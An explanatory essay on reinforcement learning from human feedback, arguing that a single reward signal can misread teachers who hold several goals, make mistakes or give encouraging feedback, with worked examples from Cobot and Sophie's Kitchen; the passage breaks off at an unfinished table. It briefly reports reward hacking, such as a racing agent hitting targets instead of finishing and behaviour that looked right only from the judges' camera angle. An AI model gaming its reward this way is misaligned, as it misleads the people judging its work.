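# Users with several partial goals and feedback mistakes: why a single reward signal may misrepresent what people want

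## How people teach a learning agent, and what a single reward assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. In a board game the scores are easy to supply because the rules determine who won. For most tasks people want a machine to do, nobody has a rule that gives the right score, and a poor rule can have odd results. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a program that steered a boat in a race and hit targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets earned it a higher score. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores highly but is not what the designer wanted.

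A person can supply the scores a program learns from, or supply something from which the program can work them out. The person (the teacher) watches the program (the learner) and approves, corrects or compares what it does. These methods usually treat the teacher's feedback as noisy evidence about one fixed objective. But people often want several things at once, miss what happened, or encourage a learner that is doing badly.

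### A robot with two buttons

Suppose a household robot arrives in a new home, and its owner has a remote control with plus and minus buttons. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use a similar robot as an example in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, because even a robot with good general training has to learn where a particular household keeps its things and what the people there dislike.

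The owner wants a clean kitchen, but she also wants quiet while her child sleeps, and scrubbing pans is loud. Cleanliness and quiet are both partial goals, meaning that each covers only some of what she wants and would give unwanted behaviour if the robot pursued it alone. The robot would stand still all night if it were built only for quiet, and would vacuum at two in the morning if it were built only for cleanliness.

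Some of her button presses also fail to reflect how well the robot cleaned. One evening, while she is on the phone, the robot wipes the worktop with a cloth it has just used on the bin. She looks up, sees a shining worktop and presses plus. This is a feedback mistake, which is feedback she would withdraw if she saw and understood what had happened. Another evening, the robot loads the dishwasher for the first time, takes twenty minutes and drops a spoon. She presses plus anyway to encourage it. This is social feedback, which people give to encourage, guide or be polite to a learner rather than to grade what it did.

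In each case the robot receives the same +1.

### States, actions and returns

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, which pans are dirty and, if the sensors detect it, whether the child is asleep. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. It differs from the *reward signal*, the numbers the learner receives, which may not match what the teacher wants.

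Rewards arrive over time, so the learner needs a way to add them up. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The *return* is the discounted total, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write in this form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose the reward function gives a robot 2 for wiping the worktop, 0 for fetching a brush and 5 for scrubbing the pans. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, doing these in order has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. Tidying the table for a reward of 4 and then standing still has a return of 4, so a learner that maximises return will scrub the pans. If the designer lowers γ to 0.5, the return from the scrubbing plan falls to 2 + 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25, and the learner will tidy the table instead. The owner's wishes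 are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is part of the objective, and the designer usually picks it.

Because what happens next depends partly on chance, the learner looks for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes.

### The forms that feedback takes

Plus and minus are the simplest form of rating. The owner could also score the robot from 1 to 5, pick the better of two recordings, push the robot's arm away from the glasses, clean the hob herself while the robot records her, or tell it which cloth to use. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a way to treat all of these as the same kind of evidence. In this scheme, the person always chooses from a set of options, even if nobody shows her the set. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, and she tends to choose options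 whose behaviour has a higher reward.

| Form | What the owner does | The options she chooses from, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Presses plus or minus | Plus stands for what the robot did, minus for what she expected it to do |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two recordings | The two recordings |
| Correction | Pushes the robot's arm onto another path | Every push she could have given |
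| Demonstration | Guides the robot through the task | Every way of carrying out the task |
| Advice | Says "keep off the rug" | Every instruction she might have given |

The forms of feedback differ in how much they require of the teacher and how much they convey. A demonstration conveys a lot, but the teacher has to be able to do the task. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Ratings take little effort, but they lack a fixed standard, so a robot that earned a 4 last week may earn a 3 today for the same work. A comparison needs no fixed standard because the teacher judges two recordings against each other, but a single answer conveys at most one yes or no.

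Metz and colleagues also sort feedback by the person's intent. She may evaluate ("I did not like that"), instruct ("use a different cleaner") or describe a general rule about wooden surfaces. She may also give feedback without intending to, as when she grimaces or wipes the table again after the robot has left. A designer who wants the robot to learn from the grimace has to decide what it is evidence of.

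### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons became the standard input for large systems. The modern version of the method goes back to Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), who showed people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asked which they preferred. A clip does not come with a number attached, so a formula has to connect the answers to a reward function. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

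P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two behaviours, and exp is the exponential function. If the returns are equal, the probability is one half. The returns worked out above were 6.05 for scrubbing and 4 for the quiet plan, a difference of 2.05, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2.05)), or about 0.89. The owner should therefore prefer scrubbing about nine times in ten, and the times she chooses the quiet plan count as noise.

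Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). β measures how closely the teacher's choices follow the reward. At β = 0, the teacher chooses at random. A choice with probability 0.89 at β = 1 has probability 0.74 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.99 at β = 3. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 100 to every option's reward would not change the predictions. Doubling every reward and halving β would not change them either, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a teacher is careful or just has strong preferences.

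In practice nobody knows the returns, so the designer collects people's answers and looks for the reward function that makes them most probable. The result is a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how a person would rate or rank behaviour. Suppose that on ten evenings the owner compares a recording of loud, thorough cleaning with one of quiet, partial cleaning, and picks the loud one eight times. The best fit scores the loud cleaning higher by the natural logarithm of 8/2, about 1.39. Now suppose that on the other two evenings her child had just fallen asleep. If the data do not record this, it is a hidden context, an unrecorded circumstance that changes her answer. The fit cannot reveal it, because the formula predicts the same eight out of ten for a slightly careless person with a single goal.

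Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps for language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and fit a reward model to the results. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, here the language model, to produce answers with higher predicted reward. A penalty, weighted by a number τ, keeps the new policy close to the earlier one, because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

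With the penalty, training still favours behaviour with higher reward, but less strongly. If a robot starts out equally likely to clean loudly or quietly and the fitted difference is 1.39, Liu and colleagues' formula for the best policy under the penalty gives odds of loud cleaning of exp(1.39/τ) to 1. Whether or not the child is asleep, the robot cleans loudly on 80% of evenings with τ = 1 and 94% with τ = 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as τ shrinks towards zero.

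Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, but Liu and colleagues point out that it keeps the single numerical score and the Bradley-Terry link. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as a cornerstone of the final stage of language model training, but criticises the reward model for giving one fixed signal across requests as different as reasoning, creative writing and safety.

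### Three claims inside one assumption

The single-objective assumption behind these methods has several parts. A person can accept one and reject another, so it helps to state them separately.

1. **Fixed objective.** One reward function states what the teacher wants, and it stays the same throughout the teaching.
2. **Unrelated noise.** The teacher's feedback is that function plus noise, and the noise has nothing to do with what she wants or with the situation she is judging.
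3. **Maximisation.** The learner should estimate the function and then make the return under its estimate as large as possible.

The fixed-objective claim allows the owner to care about more than one thing. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a robot crossing a room, whose reward is a weighted sum of three features: staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A weighted sum can include as many considerations as the designer likes. But the claim requires the weights to stay fixed, so that a given amount of noise always cancels the same amount of cleaning. Researchers still build on this assumption. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and presses of an off switch as evidence about a single set of reward weights.

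Some researchers who use the framework do not take the fixed objective literally. Metz and colleagues define a "true" reward function but note that in many cases none may exist, especially where people judge by taste and may be inconsistent. Assuming a fixed objective is a stronger claim when there are many raters, because fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all their answers treats them as judging in the same way.

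In the derivation Kaufmann and colleagues give, the teacher perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance and picks whichever option looks best. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Errors should then be common when two options are close in value and very rare when they are far apart. The teacher errs about 11% of the time at a difference of 2.05, and about once in 400 choices at a difference of 6. The owner's mistake with the dirty cloth does not fit this pattern. The difference in value between a clean worktop and a contaminated one is large, and she got it wrong because she was looking elsewhere.

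Maximising an estimated reward is a choice about how to use the estimate, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Jeon and colleagues' scheme gives a probability for every candidate reward function. Computing them all is often too hard, so researchers commonly keep only the most likely function and optimise that. A learner could instead keep several candidates and act cautiously where they conflict.

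### The argument against the assumption

The case against treating feedback this way runs as follows.

- **Premise 1.** A learner built on the single-objective assumption explains every piece of feedback by one fixed reward function, and puts down to noise whatever the function does not explain.
- **Premise 2.** Some teachers have several partial goals, and which goal lies behind a given response depends on circumstances.
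- **Premise 3.** Some feedback is mistaken for reasons that lie in the situation, such as what the teacher could see.
- **Premise 4.** Some feedback is social, and does not grade the behaviour at all.
- **Premise 5.** Feedback of these kinds can push the fitted reward function away from what the teacher wants in a consistent direction, so that collecting more of it does not correct the error.
- **Premise 6.** A learner that maximises its estimate favours behaviour that the estimate scores too highly.
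- **Conclusion.** Such a learner may therefore behave in ways the teacher does not want, even with unlimited feedback and flawless optimisation.

Several partial goals challenge the assumption that a person has one fixed objective. The owner ranks the two recordings one way on evenings when her child is asleep and the opposite way on other evenings, and both rankings are correct. One reward function can represent both if it takes into account whether the child is asleep, giving loud cleaning a high number when the child is awake and a low one otherwise. This works for the robot provided that the designer knew to install the sensor, but whether one number can express several goals in general is a harder question. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that research on interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person guides the agent as it learns, does not generally consider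 settings with more than one task.

Mistakes don't change what a person wants, but they cast doubt on the assumption that feedback errors are random and occur at a constant rate. The owner does want a hygienic worktop, and her plus was an error by her own standards. Such errors would mostly cancel out if they were random, but they tend not to be. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which the learner acquired behaviour that looked right only from the human judges' camera angle. The error rate also varies from case to case. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts answers that break an explicit instruction, on which raters largely agree, with answers that trade practical help against empathy, on which reasonable people disagree and labels vary. A single error rate for the whole data set would be inaccurate for both kinds of answer.

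Social feedback challenges the same claim in a different way. The owner would press plus for the dropped spoon again, so that plus was neither a mistake nor a noisy judgment of the spoon. People do this often enough to matter, and *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites evidence that they are strongly biased towards using evaluative feedback to communicate rather than as reinforcement. The natural remedy here is a better account of what a plus means, and the objective can stay the same.

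All three do damage when a system maximises the reward. A reward model that slightly overrates a dirty but shining worktop is harmless if people only use it to describe the owner's tastes. But a robot that searches for whatever scores best will find that it can shine the worktop without cleaning it, and will keep doing so. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), hold that reward hacking is always a possibility when a system optimises an imperfect reward model. They are less pessimistic about representing one person's values with a reward function, writing that better modelling can reduce the difficulty in practice, although no designer can model context perfectly.

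Most of the disagreement is about Premise 5. Everyone in the field agrees that people are inconsistent. If the inconsistency is close to random, more data and a penalty on drift will correct most of it, and the assumption is a harmless simplification. If it depends on the situation, as it does when the child sleeps or the owner looks away, more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong function. The premises describe what can happen, but how often it happens depends on the task and on how people give feedback.

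### Why designers make the assumption anyway

The most obvious reason to use a single reward is simplicity. With one number per behaviour, fitting the reward model becomes an ordinary prediction problem, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the result. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a designer can test the reward model separately, before any policy learns from it. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula by deriving it as the description that assumes the least about someone whose choices are, on average, close to the best available. And because every signal is evidence about the same reward function, a designer can combine a demonstration with a later correction by multiplying their probabilities.

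Assuming a single reward also saves data. People can give only so much feedback, and if all of it concerns one function, each answer helps the learner estimate that function. Splitting a hundred comparisons between two goals leaves about fifty for each, and the learner must also work out which comparison belongs to which goal. Under the single-objective assumption, the learner can need little feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports, from the work of Christiano and colleagues, that feedback on as little as 1% of the learner's actions can be enough.

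Taking feedback at face value can even be the safer mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a comparison of two learners that each misjudged the teacher. One assumed the person was deliberately teaching when she was only pursuing her own goals, and the other took her behavior at face value when she was in fact teaching. The first learner always did worse. A more elaborate model of the teacher therefore helps only if it is roughly right.

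The assumption often works for narrow tasks. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite a video-game system that got good results from 15 minutes of human feedback. In a game like that, the goal rarely changes, and the teacher can see everything that matters on the screen. They also report that adding human rewards works well for all kinds of users in GridWorld, a simple test environment made of squares, but is difficult and ineffective in a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, even for experts.

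## Observing how people give feedback before building on it

How badly a single reward misleads a learner depends on how people give feedback, which a designer can observe before choosing an algorithm. Designers usually do this with a pilot study, a small trial in which people teach an early version of the system while the designer logs what they do. The log records every press of the positive feedback button as +1, whatever the teacher meant by it, so the designer also needs to know what the system had just done, what it seemed about to do, how long the person had been teaching, and what they thought the button did. Two early experiments, one with a chat program and one with a game about baking a cake, show why these details matter.

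### Feedback that dries up as the learner improves

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at the research centre Xerox PARC. Its users talk by typing, and act by typing verbs such as "hug" or "comfort". *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program of the same name that spent most of its time in LambdaMOO's Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic (in four ways) or start a "roll call" (in two ways). A roll call is a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in.

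Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The designers also counted some verbs that users already directed at each other, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. Cobot attributed any feedback to its most recent action.

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so at most about one action in twenty drew feedback.

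The standard sign of success in reinforcement learning is that average reward rises over time, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Users' tastes changed, because people in LambdaMOO value novelty and can become annoyed by a feature they enjoyed at first. Users also stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished, since they saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake.

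The evidence for the second reason comes from User M and User S, two of the most active teachers. Cobot's learned policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Its policy for User S chose social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if it had chosen evenly among nine actions. Both policies matched the rewards these users had given, and both users gave feedback less often as the months passed.

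The logs also support this reading because the absolute amount of feedback, which counts punishments and rewards equally, also fell. If users had simply grown angrier, punishments would have replaced rewards and the absolute amount would have stayed about the same. But the decline doesn't show whether users were contented or bored, since both would give less feedback. The evidence for drifting tastes is weaker still. It rests mainly on the designers' own experience of the community, and they say the effect is hard to quantify.

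The same thing could easily happen with the household robot. Suppose it does 20 jobs in the first week and the owner responds to 15 of them, with 10 pluses and 5 minuses. The average reward per job is (10 − 5)/20 = 0.25. Two months later the robot does nearly everything right, and she responds to only 2 jobs out of 20, both with a plus, so the average falls to 2/20 = 0.10. A designer who watched only the average would conclude that the robot had got worse, so a pilot needs a measure of success that does not depend on the button, such as an inspection of the kitchen.

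### A few teachers supply most of the feedback

Cobot's users gave very uneven amounts of feedback. Of the 254 people who gave any, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. User M gave 594 events, nearly a fifth of the total. For the vast majority of users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to an even spread over the nine actions. Most had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and some may not have had one.

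The designers had expected a few users to do most of the teaching, and this influenced their decision to give the reinforcement learner a separate value function for each user rather than fit one to the whole community's feedback. A value function estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. The learner picked actions from a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room.

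They had three reasons:

- **Different people like different things.** A single function could have taken account of who was present, but Cobot would have had to discover from sparse data that a user's identity mattered. Separate functions built that in from the start.
- **Learning had to be quick.** Users who saw no effect from their feedback would soon stop giving it. Recording the presence or absence of about 250 users would have made the number of possible states enormous, and separate functions kept it small.
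- **Heavy users should not decide for everyone.** With separate functions, the designers could limit how much any one person influenced Cobot's behaviour.

A heavy user can dominate pooled feedback. Suppose one user rewards roll calls 600 times, and ten others each punish them 20 times. If a designer pools all the feedback, the average is (600 − 200)/800 = +0.5, and the learner will start roll calls even when only the ten people who dislike them are present. With a separate function for each user, the learner will start roll calls for the enthusiast and avoid them for the others. But each function then has only one person's feedback to learn from, which is partly why most of Cobot's policies stayed so close to uniform.

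Separate records also showed that some people's preferences depended on circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had already been several, or when Cobot repeated an old one. User C had strong preferences about Cobot's behaviour when everyone in the room was doing roll calls. User P sometimes followed Cobot to its "home", a room where it was usually alone, and apparently had different preferences when training it there. The designers could see these patterns only because they had logged the room, the recent roll calls and the level of activity. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of users and depends on a cut-off that the researchers picked. For most users, Cobot learned a policy that ignored circumstances. Still, this is an early example of how recording context can reveal its effect on people's preferences.

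Some of the feedback had nothing to do with the nine actions. Cobot also answered questions and chatted when users spoke to it, and users sometimes rewarded or punished it for a reply. The algorithm credited that feedback to whatever Cobot had last done on its own initiative. Cobot also kept statistics on who interacted with whom. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that users began competing for a high place on its list of favourite playmates, and that one told another how hard she had worked to overtake a rival. The learning algorithm would have counted a hug given to climb this list as a mild reward, even though such a hug is no evidence that Cobot chose a good topic.

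### Rewards for what the learner should do next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, used a game called Sophie's Kitchen to study teachers more closely. Sophie, a simulated robot standing between a shelf, a table and an oven, has to learn to bake a cake. It must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, send Sophie back to the start.

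The researchers asked 18 people to teach Sophie and paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how well it could bake alone afterwards. Seventeen succeeded. The teachers could not tell Sophie what to do. They could only send it a number between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse, with the option of clicking on an object to show that the message was about that object. The researchers included the clicks to find out what people meant, but the learning algorithm did not use them and treated every message as a grade for what had just happened.

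The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many teachers also used them to give directions. Object rewards meant as feedback would have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards did. The researchers then looked for a case with only one sensible reading. When Sophie faces the shelf and the bowl or tray on it is empty, she hasn't achieved anything with it yet, so a positive reward on it can only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 people gave such rewards.

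In interviews, many of the teachers said they had used, or tried to use, object rewards to point to the next object. Others said they had never understood what the object rewards did, so some of the odd clicks may have come from confusion.

To see what such a reward does to the learner, it helps to work through one step of the algorithm. Sophie uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of the return that follows each action in each state. After every action it moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

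new Q = Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − Q)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. The researchers used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. Suppose all the estimates are still zero and Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf. The teacher clicks on the empty bowl and sends +1, meaning "now pick up the bowl". The estimate for putting the eggs down rises to 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3, and the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0. The next time Sophie holds the eggs in the same situation, Sophie will favour putting them down. With enough rewards of this kind, a learner can fall into a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that keeps earning reward without finishing the task.

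People also respond to mistakes a learner seems about to make. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of an onlooker who sharply scolds a child or a dog before it has done any harm, having guessed what it intends. A robot that turns towards the glasses with its arm raised may well get a minus for the same reason. If the log records only what the robot had already done, the minus will look like a complaint about turning.

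### Why most of the feedback is positive

On average, 69.8% of the rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that people were giving more praise because Sophie was improving.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People may treat the learner as a social being that needs encouragement, and feel bad about punishing it. Some participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may stop punishing because it seems not to work. Q-learning updates its estimates after negative feedback, but the learner often shows no immediate reaction, so it looks to the teacher as if the robot is ignoring her. Guidance probably contributes too, because a reward meant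 to direct the learner to the next object will usually be positive whether or not the learner has done anything well.

A designer would need to respond differently to each of these explanations. If people are encouraging the learner, many of the pluses carry little information about the action they follow. If people have given up on punishment, the pluses may be accurate, and the problem is that they leave bad actions unmarked.

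An experiment with recordings helps to separate the two. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested whether people are kinder to a cute robot. They gave a one-armed robot either a cute face or a plain one, shown on a tablet. The cute face had large eyes set low, like a baby's, and the plain one had small eyes set higher. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area, and pressed "p" or "n" as it moved. Each person saw four recordings with each face, and the robot failed in half of them.

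People rated the cute face as cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 against 2.79 for the plain face. They also gave it an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, against 1.71 for the plain face. For a single person, those ratios would mean that about 73% and 63% of responses were positive. The difference in ratios could be due to chance. Even a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, gave a p-value of 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Eggers and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, although their conclusion states that cuteness has a statistical effect. People also tended to rate whichever robot they saw first more highly, and the gripper stopped working on the second day.

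People gave mostly positive feedback to both faces, which is the more useful result for a designer. The robot was not learning, so its progress cannot explain this. The researchers had also told people that their feedback would be used later and would not affect what they were watching, so nobody had reason to feel ignored. Encouragement is therefore a plausible cause, and some participants encouraged the robot aloud or remarked that it was trying its best. But the recordings do not fully rule out accurate grading, because a robot that fails to place the toy may still make several good movements on the way.

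People can keep praising a learner even when it does very badly. Eggers and colleagues cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which people trained a program to play Tetris, and 17% of them kept giving positive feedback even though it played terribly. The designer could learn almost nothing about how well the program was playing from a high share of positive feedback from those teachers.

### Giving people more than one button

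One way to find out what people mean by a reward is to give them another way to express it, then see whether they use the reward differently. Thomaz and Breazeal did this in several new versions of Sophie's Kitchen, which they presented together in a 2008 article, *Teachable robots*.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) first added guidance, which they describe in a follow-up also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. It let people direct the learner, Sophie, as well as grade it. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". Sophie paused for a second and a half before each action to give the teacher time to click. If the teacher clicked, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Otherwise, it chose in the usual way.

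Another version let people encourage the robot by addressing a message to Sophie itself, separately from their feedback on the task. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing the 2008 article, reports that this evened out the positive and negative rewards. The result supports the encouragement explanation, because a separate place for encouragement should have made little difference if people had been praising Sophie only for good actions.

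Another version addressed the suspicion that punishment seemed useless to people. After a negative reward, Sophie updated its estimates as before, but also reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. MacQuarrie reports that people felt less ignored when they gave negative rewards, and that the robot learned faster.

The table shows average results for ordinary players. Fewer than thirty people took part in the guidance comparison, and 97 took part online in the undo response comparison.

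| Version | Measure | Without the change | With the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% fewer |
| Guidance | Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 55% fewer |
| Guidance | Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% fewer |
| Undo | Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% fewer |
| Undo | Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% fewer |
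| Undo | Actions needed to learn the task | 256 | 224 | 12% fewer |

All the differences except the last (p = 0.095) were statistically significant. The two comparisons started from very different baselines, so the table cannot show whether guidance helped more than undo.

MacQuarrie reports that guidance reduced the number of actions by 39%. That figure matches a separate test in which one of the researchers trained twenty agents under a strict protocol, giving guidance at every opportunity in half of the sessions. Ordinary players gained more from guidance than this expert did, perhaps because they needed far more actions without it. They averaged 816, compared with about 150 for the expert, although the expert's version of the task was slightly simpler.

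These results show that people will use a guidance button if they have one, and that it helps. They do not show how much harm the misread rewards had been doing. Guidance also tells the learner which object to use next, which should speed up learning even if the teacher had never misused the reward. To separate the two effects, a designer could run a pilot that records guidance clicks without letting the learner use them, and check whether the ordinary rewards then match the learner's last action more closely.

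### What teachers believe about the learner

People adjust their teaching as they form an idea of how the learner works. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline during a session, as it had with Cobot, but it increased. People averaged 0.77 rewards per action over a whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action or more. In interviews, they said they had given more feedback once they realised it was working, even though Sophie did not react at once. Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, but these teachers gave the most feedback later in the session, when it was least useful.

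Cobot's users and Sophie's teachers were in very different situations, which may explain the opposite trends. Sophie's teachers came for a single session, had nothing else to do and earned more if Sophie baked well. Cobot's users were chatting with friends over five months and gained only amusement from its progress. A household robot's owner is more like Cobot's users, so a one-hour laboratory pilot would probably overstate how much feedback the owner will give in the long run.

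Teachers also notice when a control has no effect. Many people tried the object-specific rewards at first but later stopped, saying that they did not seem to work. The algorithm did in fact treat object-specific rewards like any other reward. A designer who looked only at the end of the session would have seen few object rewards and might have concluded that people did not want to guide the robot.

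A learner can correct a teacher's understanding of it by showing what it is unsure about. In another version of the game, Sophie looked back and forth between objects before acting, and did so for longer when it was uncertain. MacQuarrie reports that people then gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure the gap between what teachers mean to teach and what the learner picks up. In their study, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle by showing it sets of tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. Before each example, the teacher wrote down what she wanted it to show. A language model matched her words to concepts from a list, and the system compared those concepts with what the robot had learned. In one of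 their illustrations, a teacher writes that she wants the robot to recognise large tokens and then shows it three small ones.

The score runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for a complete mismatch. The formula subtracts from 1 the share of learned concepts that the teacher intended, but anyone who wants to reuse it should check it first, because it doesn't match another of the paper's examples. In that example, a teacher intends to show different shapes and different colours, and the robot learns only about the colours. Richter and colleagues give this a score of 0.5, but their formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, since the teacher intended the one thing the robot learned. Dividing by the number of intended concepts instead gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, which is more useful to a designer who wants to know what the teacher failed to get across.

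People taught the robot more successfully when the system gave them feedback based on their intentions than when it reported only the robot's performance or gave no feedback. This suggests that some poor feedback comes from people misunderstanding the learner, and that designers can improve it by explaining the learner better. It is uncertain whether the gain would extend from a small puzzle to a household task, where nobody can list all the concepts in advance.

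Other researchers have tried to find out what people would do if no interface limited them. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) argue in *Teaching is a Process* that teachers who work with a live robot keep adapting to its flaws, which hides how they would prefer to teach. The researchers therefore showed 34 people six short videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked them after each one how they would help. One robot was learning to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of medication across a table.

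They built a framework called TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies) from the 204 written answers. A trigger is what the teacher notices, an objective is what she wants to change, a signal is how she communicates it, and a strategy is her overall approach. Someone who sees the arm swing sideways (trigger) and wants more precise movements (objective) might advise the robot to make shorter ones (signal) as part of coaching it step by step (strategy). People often skipped steps, for instance by suggesting a change to prevent an error that had not yet happened.

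The answers suggest that a single reward can hide differences in what people want. Some people judged the robot by the demands of the task and others by how much it had improved, so the same clumsy movement could earn a minus from one person and a plus from another. Some wanted a better result, some wanted a tidier way of getting there, and others wanted the robot to know where the furniture was. Many did not want to give feedback at all. They thought it would help to add a sensor, rewrite the program or remove some of the vases, which they could not do by giving a plus or a minus.

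People also chose to say nothing, for different reasons. Some thought the robot had mastered the task, some wanted it to explore by itself, and at least one had run out of ideas. *Learning Something from Nothing* identifies silence as the hardest kind of feedback for an algorithm to handle. Programmers often code it as 0, halfway between positive and negative feedback, but that value can't represent both a teacher who is satisfied and one who has given up.

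Participants said what they would do, but they may act differently with a real robot. One researcher did the main coding, although colleagues reviewed it at length. Hilpert et al. call the results exploratory, and they are most useful for deciding what to look for in a pilot.

### What to measure in a pilot

A small pilot can reveal a common pattern. Fifteen of 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 94% for the true share among similar players. That range is enough to show that the behaviour is common, but too wide to set a number in an algorithm. Rare patterns are easier to miss. If one user in ten uses the button in an unusual way, a pilot with 18 people has a 15% chance of including none of them (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15), and one with 30 people has a 4% chance.

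For the household robot, a useful pilot would record the following:

- **The number of responses per job, week by week, next to an independent check of the kitchen.** If responses fall while the kitchen gets cleaner, the owner is probably satisfied. If they fall while it stays dirty, she has probably lost interest or given up.
- **The share of pluses for recordings that the designer knows to be good or bad.** Many pluses for clear failures would point to encouragement, or to errors that the owner could not see.
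- **What the robot had just done and what it seemed about to do at each press.** Pluses that fit the next action better than the last one are probably guidance.
- **How much of the feedback comes from each member of the household.** This would show whether one enthusiastic teenager is about to set the rules for everyone else.
- **The time, the room, who is at home and who is asleep.** If the same person reverses her answer when one of these changes, the robot may need to know about it.
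- **The owner's answer, for a sample of presses, to "What did you want the robot to learn from that?"** Her answers would reveal false beliefs about what the button does, as well as wishes that it cannot express.
- **The presses she would take back after watching a recording with a clear view of what happened.** These are feedback mistakes, and the designer can check whether they cluster in particular situations, such as when she is on the phone.

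## Deciding what a plus or a minus means

Even with a good log, the designer still has to decide how the learning algorithm should treat the owner's +1 for the dropped spoon. The table applies the four main readings to that +1, and then to the following month, when the robot loads the dishwasher well and the owner no longer bothers to press anything.

| Reading | What the plus teaches the robot | What the later silence does |
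|---|---|---|
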